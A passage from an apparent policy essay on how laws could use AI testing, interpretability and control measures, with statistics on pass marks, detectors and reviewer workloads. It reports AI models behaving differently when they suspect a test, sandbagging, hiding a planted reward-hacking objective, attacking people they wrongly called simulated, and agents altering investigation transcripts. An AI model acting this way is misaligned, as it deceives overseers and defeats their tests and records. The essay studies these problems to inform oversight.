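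The formula also holds only if the trials are independent. If the 300 tasks are really ten situations reworded 30 times each, they may be worth little more than ten trials, and ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. Selective reporting can also make a clean result misleading. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. A developer that tests ten such versions and publishes only the best result has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that passes.

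Unrepresentative tests weaken the bound further, because it covers only situations like those in the test. If 1% of the agent's real work is of a kind the testers didn't foresee, the agent could fail at all of it, and the overall bound would double to about 2%. Scores can differ widely between samples. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. An average over any sample is a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because attackers look for inputs that work and reuse them.

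### When a model suspects a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. Evaluation invariance is the degree to which its behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

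Evaluation awareness is now very common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes pre-release testing in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes. A model could consider this every time without behaving any differently, so the figure does not show how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated or, more importantly, whether its behaviour stayed the same when it did.

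In Anthropic's own audits, investigators looked at Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Reading the model's written reasoning is not enough to find out, because awareness is "not always verbalized", as Anthropic acknowledged about Mythos 5.

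XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the July incident led to a dispute between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Either cause would produce the same good test scores, but only better training would also improve behavior in real use.

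Models that suspect a test can also behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July evaluation for AISI. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. That seems right, since a developer could otherwise excuse almost any bad result.

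A legal pass mark can become much less reliable if an agent behaves better when it considers that it might be in a test. Suppose a law accepts 300 clean trials as proof that an agent misuses passwords less than 1% of the time. In a bad case, the agent never misuses a password when it considers that it might be in a test, but does so 10% of the time otherwise. If it considers the possibility in 96% of trials, only 12 of the 300 show how it behaves when it doesn't. The chance that all 12 are clean is 0.9^12, or 28%. The agent would therefore pass more than a quarter of the time, although its misuse rate is ten times the legal limit whenever it doesn't consider that it might be in a test. Nobody knows whether a current model behaves like this, but the assessor could not rule it out by counting clean trials, and could not reliably identify the 12 that mattered.

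### Deliberate underperformance

The corresponding problem for capability tests is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises AISI's findings up to December 2025, which are now a year old. Models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but AISI had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but listed as a limitation of its assessment that they might have more than it believed.

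A legal ceiling on capability would reward low scores. A model that deliberately underperformed would pass, and so would a model whose developer gave it poor tools, too little time or clumsy prompts during testing. Weak testing is probably the bigger worry for now, because it can happen without any deception by the model, and a company under commercial pressure might not notice that it had tested badly.

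High scores are much harder to fake than low ones. A model cannot break into Zero Energy by pretending it can, and although it might cheat, a careful reader of the transcript can usually catch that. A law can therefore reasonably attach duties, such as stronger safeguards or tighter security, to a high capability score. Exempting a developer because of a low score is much riskier unless the law also governs how hard the developer tries to draw out the model's capabilities.

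### What a statute could specify

Existing laws require some evaluation, and a legislature could add more detailed requirements without choosing a particular test. It could name the risk areas and require a written threat model for each. Google's report covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons, so such a list would not be new to large developers.

The law could also specify when testing happens. Testing only before public release would miss models that a company uses internally, and a result can stop being valid when the company changes the model or its tools. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings should include the conditions under which they hold, and that new releases and serious incidents should trigger fresh reviews. Evaluators also need enough time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, which is short when a single run typically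 takes 15 hours and evaluators may discover a setup error halfway through.

A statute could guarantee evaluators access to both the model customers will use and a version without safeguards, because tests of the two measure different things. It could also let evaluators choose their own tasks and keep them secret, so that the developer cannot train the model on them.

Effort is harder to define, but a law could require developers to test with at least the tools, running time and number of attempts that a plausible attacker could afford. A break-in to Zero Energy cost $168, so this need not be expensive. The law could also require developers to record what they tried, so that a reviewer can spot obvious omissions.

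Reporting rules would be the easiest improvement. The law could require developers to disclose which version they tested, whether the safeguards were on, how many runs they started and how many they excluded, what went wrong in the setup, and whether anyone checked the transcripts for cheating. For behaviour tests, it could also require them to report how often the model showed signs of detecting the test and how that affected the results. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether 300 clean trials should count as 300 trials, as 12 or as almost none.

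Legislators could not yet set a numerical pass mark for good behaviour with much confidence, because no one can infer the failure rate in use from the failure rate in tests when the model often identifies the situation as a possible test. A limit on how much a model may improve novices' success would also be hard to enforce while the interval from the largest public trial runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Naming a specific test in the statute would be even worse, because models may solve it sooner than expected. OpenAI's models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, although AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

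## Interpretability: what examining a model's internals can and cannot show

Clean test runs don't show how the coding agent will behave in situations nobody tested, and interpretability might help fill that gap. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists greater assurance about AI behaviour among the field's aims. As of December 2026, researchers can often find useful leads inside a model and sometimes explain a particular action, but they cannot inspect a model and certify that it has no dangerous tendencies.

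### A refused loan is a different problem

Some laws already require lenders to explain automated decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the opacity of AI models legally prevents companies from using them in some cases, such as mortgage assessment.

An applicant who is refused a loan needs the main reasons, such as too much existing debt, to correct a mistake or challenge unfair treatment. The lender can check such an explanation without looking inside the model, by running the same application again with less debt. If debt was the reason, the decision should change.

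A safety evaluator wants to know what a model will do in new situations, including ones where it might conceal something. A list of reasons for one past decision does not show this. Conversely, a laboratory might discover a dangerous tendency in a model and still be unable to explain a particular decision to the applicant it affected. Legislators sometimes conflate these two kinds of explanation. The US Senate's Roadmap for AI Policy, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, begins with laws that require an understanding of how an automated system works and then raises possible "explainability" requirements for high-risk uses generally. A bill that required explainability without specifying who needs the explanation, and of what, could let a developer comply with a paragraph written for customers.

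### Probes

A probe is a small detector that reads a model's activations. To build one for the coding agent, researchers collect examples in which an agent misuses a password and examples in which it does not, and record the activations for each. They then choose a weight *w* for every activation *a*, and a constant *b*, so that the sum

*s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

is high for the first group and low for the second. The output is a single score, and the developer decides how high it must be to raise an alarm. Running a probe costs very little, because the model computes the activations anyway. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating at its task, while the model is still running. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability.

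A probe may have learned to detect something that often accompanies a behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. If every example of misuse contained the word "password" and few of the others did, the probe may be detecting the word. Researchers can check this with new examples, such as one in which an agent discusses a password at length without misusing it. But they need to know the right answer for each example, and for deception they rarely do unless they induced it themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute found probes useful for identifying models that deliberately underperformed, but also "fragile and easily confused".

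### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who build a probe have to decide in advance what to look for, whereas sparse autoencoders can reveal patterns that nobody thought to label.

Their inventors were trying to solve a problem with neurons, the individual units inside a model. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. It converts the list of activations *a* into a much longer list *f*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original list from it. Training minimises

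‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|

where *â* is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry in the long list is called a feature. A person or an AI model names it by reading the passages in which it is most active.

The output is therefore a list of named features, each with a strength. Amodei's examples include one for hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively, and one for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

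Such a list can be wrong in several ways. The rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly, and the missing part may matter. A feature's name may fit the passages that suggested it but not others. Researchers can check this by using the name to predict where the feature will be active in new text. They also need a control, because an autoencoder can extract features even from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Common summary scores don't reliably distinguish those features from ones that reflect something a model learned.

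*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method that describes activations in sentences. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and another reconstructs the activation from that description. Both are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but the training does not directly reward faithfulness, so a fluent description may contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples with other methods.

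### Circuits and interventions

Finding a feature shows that the model contains certain information, but the model may not use it. Circuit tracing follows how features affect one another as the model produces an answer. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". Circuit tracing produces a diagram of these steps, usually for one question. By 2025 Anthropic had traced only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

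A circuit traced through autoencoder features inherits the autoencoder's errors. Arora, Wu and colleagues avoid these errors in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons, which they found to be as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. The resulting circuit diagram can still leave out an important route.

The best check is an intervention, in which researchers change something inside the model and see how its behaviour changes. This gives better evidence of a cause than a correlation does. If the Dallas diagram is right, replacing the model's internal representation of "Texas" with that of "California" should change the answer to Sacramento. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

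Interventions can mislead too. A large change may disrupt the model generally, so researchers should compare it with a random change of the same size. If changing a component has no effect, the component may still matter, because others may do the same job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. Pushing a model towards "honesty" can also make it confess to things it doesn't do, as happened in a large comparison of auditing tools.

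### Looking for planted flaws

An auditing game can test whether examining a model's internals helps an auditor. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. A red team trains a model to have a particular flaw, and auditors who don't know what the flaw is try to find it.

Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. The red team trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading of its answers during training, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four investigating teams identified the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, whereas the fourth could only query the model. Amodei writes that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

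The game is good evidence that auditors need more than the ability to ask a model questions. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the winning teams also had the training data, which can be searched for suspicious documents without understanding the model's internals. The game also tested only one model with one flaw, and it cannot be repeated with anyone who has learned the answer.

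In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent to repeat the exercise thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of an open model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and also trained them not to admit it. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any of the guesses was right.

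With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. Adding a second AI model that wrote many varied passages for the target to continue helped most, raising the rate to 58.0%. This method needs no access to activations. The interpretability tools did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models that had undergone the more effective training against confession. Steering models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3% overall, because it produced false confessions that led the agent to investigate problems that did not exist.

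The agent often failed because it did not make good use of good evidence. In one case, the hidden behaviour was to write code that appeared to solve impossible problems but had the answers to the tests built in. A sparse autoencoder turned up features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, an excellent clue, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, autoencoder features helped the agent discover a bias against AI regulation. It succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts with them and 1 of 16 without them, but in 15 of 16 with two of the prompting tools.

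These results probably understate what a skilled auditor could do. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use the tools better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found that agents with natural language autoencoders outperformed the baselines on an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to its training data. But planted flaws may be unusually easy to find, because the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. A tendency that developed over the whole of training might leave a much fainter trace.

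### System cards and investigations

In its assessments of models, Anthropic has used interpretability mainly to check whether a model classifies its situation as a test. For its 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, its researchers used natural language autoencoders and found cases where the model classified its situation as an evaluation but did not mention this in its output. The estimate that awareness of testing shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts also depends on evidence from the model's internals.

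Tests of behaviour alone could not have produced these findings, but the findings are hard to check. Readers of the Mythos 5.2 result cannot tell how often the method detects awareness that is not there. If it does so often, much of the 43% could be false alarms. The comparison with earlier models is more informative than the 43% figure, provided the method's error rate is about the same for every model.

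Companies also need interpretability more than they did a year ago. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models write down less of their reasoning, reviewers who read only what the models write will miss more.

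The investigations of the July 2026 incidents differed in their use of interpretability. Anthropic's interpretability team worked on the company's inquiry into Mythos 5's attacks during the UK institute's test. The outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's own 51-page account contains the word "interpretability". METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. Examining activations would have been a useful check on the tampered record. But METR could not even query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

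### How much progress there has been

In 2025 Amodei set a goal for Anthropic that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His larger goal was an "MRI for AI" that could reliably diagnose even very advanced models. He would "bet strongly" on reaching that within five to ten years, but he worried that AI might advance too quickly for it to arrive in time.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team was losing confidence in some of the same methods. In 2025 it published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Probes built on autoencoder features were worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests. That December, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring whether its methods helped. They wrote that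 most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. The coding agent's behaviour is an example.

Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding how models work, and now prioritizes research likely to help safety within 18 months. A team can detect problems without explaining a whole model, so this change does not mean that the 2027 goal has failed. But nothing published by early December 2026 comes close to showing that interpretability reliably detects most problems in a frontier model.

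Some sceptics think complete explanations may never be possible. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues that neural networks resemble markets and evolved organisms, which nobody designed and which may have no simpler description than their own operation. He also cites a worry from Chris Olah, a founder of the field, that many features may be too rare to find, like "dark matter". Ball concludes that rules requiring perfect explainability will age badly. He is probably right, but this is an argument against only the most demanding mandates. A probe can catch password misuse without anyone understanding the rest of the model. Rare features are a more serious problem for assurance, because a developer who wants to show that a model has no dangerous tendency has to account for them too.

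In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons, the basic units of a model, had been readable all along. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job and how much weak activity to include. Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

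*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of neurons. A second AI model that read only a neuron's description could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers disabled a neuron and substituted activity simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the performance that such a substitution could restore. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that an analyst can ignore most of the activity at any moment.

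That last result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest. Someone analysing a frontier model may therefore face far more active parts at once, even if each is easy to describe. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the findings apply to models with unpublished designs, although some of the findings probably do.

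The neuron research is an advance that makes the most pessimistic views of interpretability harder to defend, but it does not yet provide a safety test. Even with a correct description of a neuron for "administrator credentials", the company would not know whether its agent will use the password, because that depends on how thousands of neurons act together in a particular situation. Early practical results are mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

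Shone and Dunlap also tested methods that developers sometimes use to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model treated this way could convincingly fail a quiz and still contain the information for anyone who knows how to recover it, which bears directly on claims like the one about pathogens. An auditor with access to the model's internals would have a chance of noticing the hidden knowledge.

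### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive cases and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. That sounds accurate enough to rely on. If 1 case in 1,000 is deceptive, the probability that an alarm is correct is

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019

or about 2%. In 100,000 runs of the coding agent, 100 would involve deception and the detector would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 honest runs. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need about 850 hours to find the 95 real cases.

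The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common deception is. An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of deception by 19, which is its 95% detection rate divided by its 5% false alarm rate. If 1 case in 20 is deceptive, half of the alarms are correct. The detector can therefore be nearly useless for screening all of an agent's work but quite informative after an incident, when investigators already have reason to suspect a few runs.

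A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates, made independent errors, and checked every alarm from the first, about 27% of the alarms it confirmed would be correct. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably make many of the same errors, so the improvement would be smaller.

When a developer assesses a whole model, nobody knows how common deception is. After an alarm, an expert who initially saw a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model was deceptive should raise that estimate to about 2%, while one who started at 1 in 10 should raise it to 68%. They could agree completely about the detector and still disagree about whether to release the model. A law that ordered a developer to halt after an alarm would in effect settle that disagreement, so it would be more sensible for an alarm to trigger an investigation.

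Auditors have also made bad mistakes when deception was far more common than 1 in 1,000. *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, organised by the AI Security Institute, in which a team tried to work out which models were deliberately underperforming. The team had 160 person-hours for reading transcripts, prompting the models and using deception probes, and 80 more for methods that involved further training. It put the probability of deliberate underperformance above 90% for all three models that were performing normally. It put the probability at 25% for one model that was underperforming deliberately, and called it "the only model that should be deployed". The team used several kinds of evidence, so the probes were not the only source of error, but having them did not prevent these mistakes.

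### What a law could ask for now

A law could require frontier developers to disclose how they use interpretability. Amodei supported this in 2025, although he thought it was too early to require its use. A useful disclosure would name the methods and the model version, describe what the developer looked for and found, and give any error rates it has measured. It would also say whether the developer trained the model against any of its detectors, since that can teach a model to evade them. A company that used no interpretability would have to report that too. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* supports disclosure but expresses doubt that it would be enough to rank companies' efforts. Disclosure may be more useful for helping outsiders distinguish a thorough search that found nothing from a brief one.

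The law could also give outside researchers access to weights and activations, under the security arrangements that auditors already use for other confidential material. Most published neuron research uses open models, and access would let outsiders test whether its findings hold for the models that most concern regulators. Few people could do this work. *Reverse engineering*, part of an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 people work full time on this approach.

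A narrower duty would have helped after the Hugging Face attack. The law could require a developer to preserve any model involved in a serious incident, together with the complete transcripts, and to let investigators run it. They could recompute the activations at the moment an agent decided to join the attack. This would cost a large company little, and it does not depend on how good interpretability is today, because investigators could apply better methods to the same evidence in two years.

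A pass mark is much further off, because it would need a test that specialists accept and detectors with known error rates. FAS suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, could develop common measures, but acknowledges that this may be premature. AuditBench is one possible starting point. Anthropic has tried another, in which auditors examined versions of an internal model that the company had trained to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data. But Anthropic did not train those models to hide their sabotage, so detecting them would not show that an audit could detect a model that hides it.

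The number of test cases needed is a further obstacle. For half of all alarms to be correct when 1 case in 1,000 is deceptive, the false alarm rate has to be below about 0.1%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes around 3,000 independent honest cases with no false alarms. Showing with the same confidence that the detector catches at least 95% of deceptive cases takes 59 independent deceptive cases with none missed. AuditBench has 56 models, but they share 14 behaviours and one underlying model, so they count as far fewer than 56 independent cases. The test models would also have to conceal their flaws about as well as a future frontier model might, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which training method would achieve that.

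## Control: limiting and monitoring what a model does

Neither tests nor interpretability can yet rule out that the coding agent will misuse the administrator's password. With control, the company assumes that the agent might do so and sets up its systems so that misuse would do little damage or be discovered quickly. Part of this setup is unusually easy to check, because an inspector can look up which files the agent's account can open without having to predict what the agent would do with them.

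### Alignment, security and content filters

Alignment means making a model reliably pursue the goals its developers intended. An aligned agent leaves the password alone even when nobody is monitoring it. Control has to work when alignment has failed. AISI considers alignment unsolved and concludes that this makes it more important to track what agents do while they are in use.

Security protects a company against people, such as a thief who wants the model's weights, while control guards against harm the model itself might cause. The two share many tools, including limited accounts and access logs, and the EU's Code of Practice partly merges them. Kodama and Chen note that the Code's minimum security goal covers insider threats, including a model copying itself out of the company. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) instead requires a large developer's safety framework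 to cover the security of unreleased weights and, as a separate item, the risk that a model circumvents the company's oversight. The separation is useful because a company can have excellent defences against hackers while giving its own agents very broad access.

Content filters guard against misuse by users. They block a question about culturing a pathogen, or the answer to it, but they don't stop an agent from deleting a database while carrying out a harmless request. A statute that required "safeguards" without specifying which ones might let a developer comply with filters alone.

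### What the measures do

Restricted permissions limit what an agent can reach, whatever its intentions, as long as the restrictions hold. They also make the agent less useful, for example by preventing it from speeding up a customer database it cannot open, so companies have a constant incentive to widen access.

Logging records what each agent did, when, and on whose instructions. Reviewers and investigators depend on these logs, although logging prevents nothing by itself. METR found altered transcripts when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, so logs also have to be stored where agents can't change them.

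Automated monitoring uses software, often a second AI model, to look for suspicious activity. UK AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) explains that monitoring can catch mistakes as well as unauthorised actions, and can trigger either an automatic safeguard or a human review. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how frontier companies review their own agents' transcripts after the agents have acted. A monitor flags suspicious transcripts, and employees decide whether the activity is concerning and how to respond. This review may come soon enough to stop a slow sabotage of the company's safety research, but too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

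A human approval requirement means that a model can't take a risky action until a person agrees to it. This can prevent irreversible harm if the person understands the request and has time to think about it. The last resort is to shut agents down. To do this, the company must know which agents are running and where, which is difficult when agents can start other agents.

All of these measures can fail. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI all announced serious failures to contain agents in the weeks before 24 August 2026. Measures that depend on someone recognising misbehaviour also become weaker as models become stronger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, quotes a researcher who expects that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A finding that a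 monitor works should therefore lapse when the company uses that monitor on a more capable agent.

Many monitors read models' visible reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming a less dependable basis for monitoring. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than they had anticipated. If a law required developers to monitor visible reasoning, developers could fully comply while their monitors caught less and less.

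Lawmakers could require developers to measure how much their monitors catch with and without a model's visible reasoning, and to notify the regulator when a new model is harder to monitor than the last one. This would be more sensible than forbidding changes that make reasoning harder to read. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce the ability to scrutinise AI, but a strict ban could make models less safe. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that process supervision, which trains a model on the steps of its reasoning as well as on its answers, might make models safer but also make their reasoning less useful to monitors.

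### Why internal deployment is the hard case

Companies use their strongest models themselves before anyone else can. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argued that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do part of their job helps the leading company move further ahead. They expected that companies might increasingly cut back public releases to keep that advantage.

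Nineteen months later, Mills reported that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, though she gives safety as the reason. More than two dozen sources described the debates to her. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

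Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why internal use can be riskier than a public release of the same model. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Internal agents may also read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. Employees with the right permissions can rewrite an agent's instructions, so one careless or malicious person could redirect it. When several agents call on one another, it becomes difficult to define the boundaries of the system that needs assessing.

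When a company releases a model, users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors look for weaknesses. A model used only inside the company gets none of this scrutiny, and the public usually learns about it only if the company discloses it or something goes wrong. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the July Hugging Face break-in.

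The effects also extend outside the company, because a model that helps design its successor influences what the company later sells. A hidden flaw in the first model could affect the second.

Much of the law is still written for companies that develop a product, test it and then sell it. SB 53 addresses internal use more directly than most laws, but it ties the public transparency report to making a model available to third parties. It also calls for developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, a word the California Legislature did not define. Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long staff use the model, how much they use it or how far the company relies on its output. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume that models they keep in-house fall outside the EU's AI Act, but the Code ties its most detailed reports to placing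 a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for internal models, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's processes.

Models also change between assessments. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January and spends February training it further on internal data and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be considerably more capable, yet no single change met the company's own criteria for a new disclosure. The company will eventually file a quarterly report, but under SB 53 this is a summary without the underlying data, and the state cannot independently check it.

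Some critics would close the gap by directly limiting how companies use models internally. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, reports that Amodei has suggested a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to be publicly available throughout that period. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would allow companies to use only publicly released models for internal research. Brinton estimated from a METR chart that, between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so it leaves out any earlier use by smaller groups.

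These proposals would expose models to many more critics, but they treat fitness for release and fitness for internal use as the same thing. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen may be very dangerous if strangers can use it but fairly safe if only a few vetted researchers can. Another model might refuse every dangerous question and still be a poor choice to run a company's training cluster unattended. A release requirement would also pressure a company to publish a model it considers unsafe, since it could not otherwise use the model for research. A waiting period without compulsory release avoids that problem, but it would provide little assurance unless someone outside the company examined the model during the wait.

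A US government review scheme might also restrict internal use. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported that the scheme would log access to submitted models in detail during a 30-day review and limit their use by the company's employees.

### The cost of human review

Suppose a company's agents take ten million actions a day and an automated monitor flags 0.1% of them for human review. At five minutes each, the 10,000 flagged actions would take about 833 hours to review, which would require about 104 people working eight hours each. Because agents also run at weekends, the company would need about 146 reviewers working five-day weeks, before allowing for holidays.

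A large developer can afford this. If each reviewer cost $150,000 a year, the total would be about $22 million, a tiny fraction of what the largest developers spend on computing. But no developer could meet a requirement to have people review every action, because at five minutes per action it would take about 104,000 reviewers each day.

The number of reviewers depends heavily on the assumptions. If a reviewer needs half an hour to understand a long transcript, the company needs 625 reviewers instead of 104. If the agents' work grows tenfold and the monitor flags the same share, it needs ten times as many reviewers. The cheapest way to reduce the cost of review is to make the monitor less sensitive. Halving the share of flagged actions halves the staff, but reviewers no longer see the actions the monitor rated least suspicious among those it used to flag, which may include the most carefully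 disguised. A law that required review of all flagged actions, without any rule on what the monitor must flag, would give companies a financial reason to flag less.

Reviewers may also become inattentive. Suppose ten of the day's ten million actions are seriously harmful and the monitor flags nine of them. Each reviewer handles 96 cases a day and sees a harmful one about every 12 working days. After more than a thousand false alarms in a row, a reviewer could easily approve the harmful action out of habit. Reviewers who expect occasional planted cases are more likely to stay alert, and the planted cases also show how often reviewers miss harmful actions.

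Requiring approval before an action takes effect is even more demanding. Ten thousand requests a day is about seven a minute, which would keep about 35 people busy around the clock, with more needed at peak times to prevent a queue. Each agent would wait at least five minutes for an answer. A company could reasonably accept this for deletions and changes to its security settings, but probably not for much of its ordinary work.

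### What a statute could require

The law could require developers to report cases in which a model subverts their controls. SB 53 already requires this within 15 days, but only if the model used deception and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, keeps the same deadline and nearly the same test. These tests would exclude many informative failures. A legislature could also require a confidential quarterly count of lesser cases, including ones in which a safeguard stopped the agent, so that a regulator could notice a rising trend before a disaster. One weakness of reporting duties is that a company that monitors its agents poorly will find little to report.

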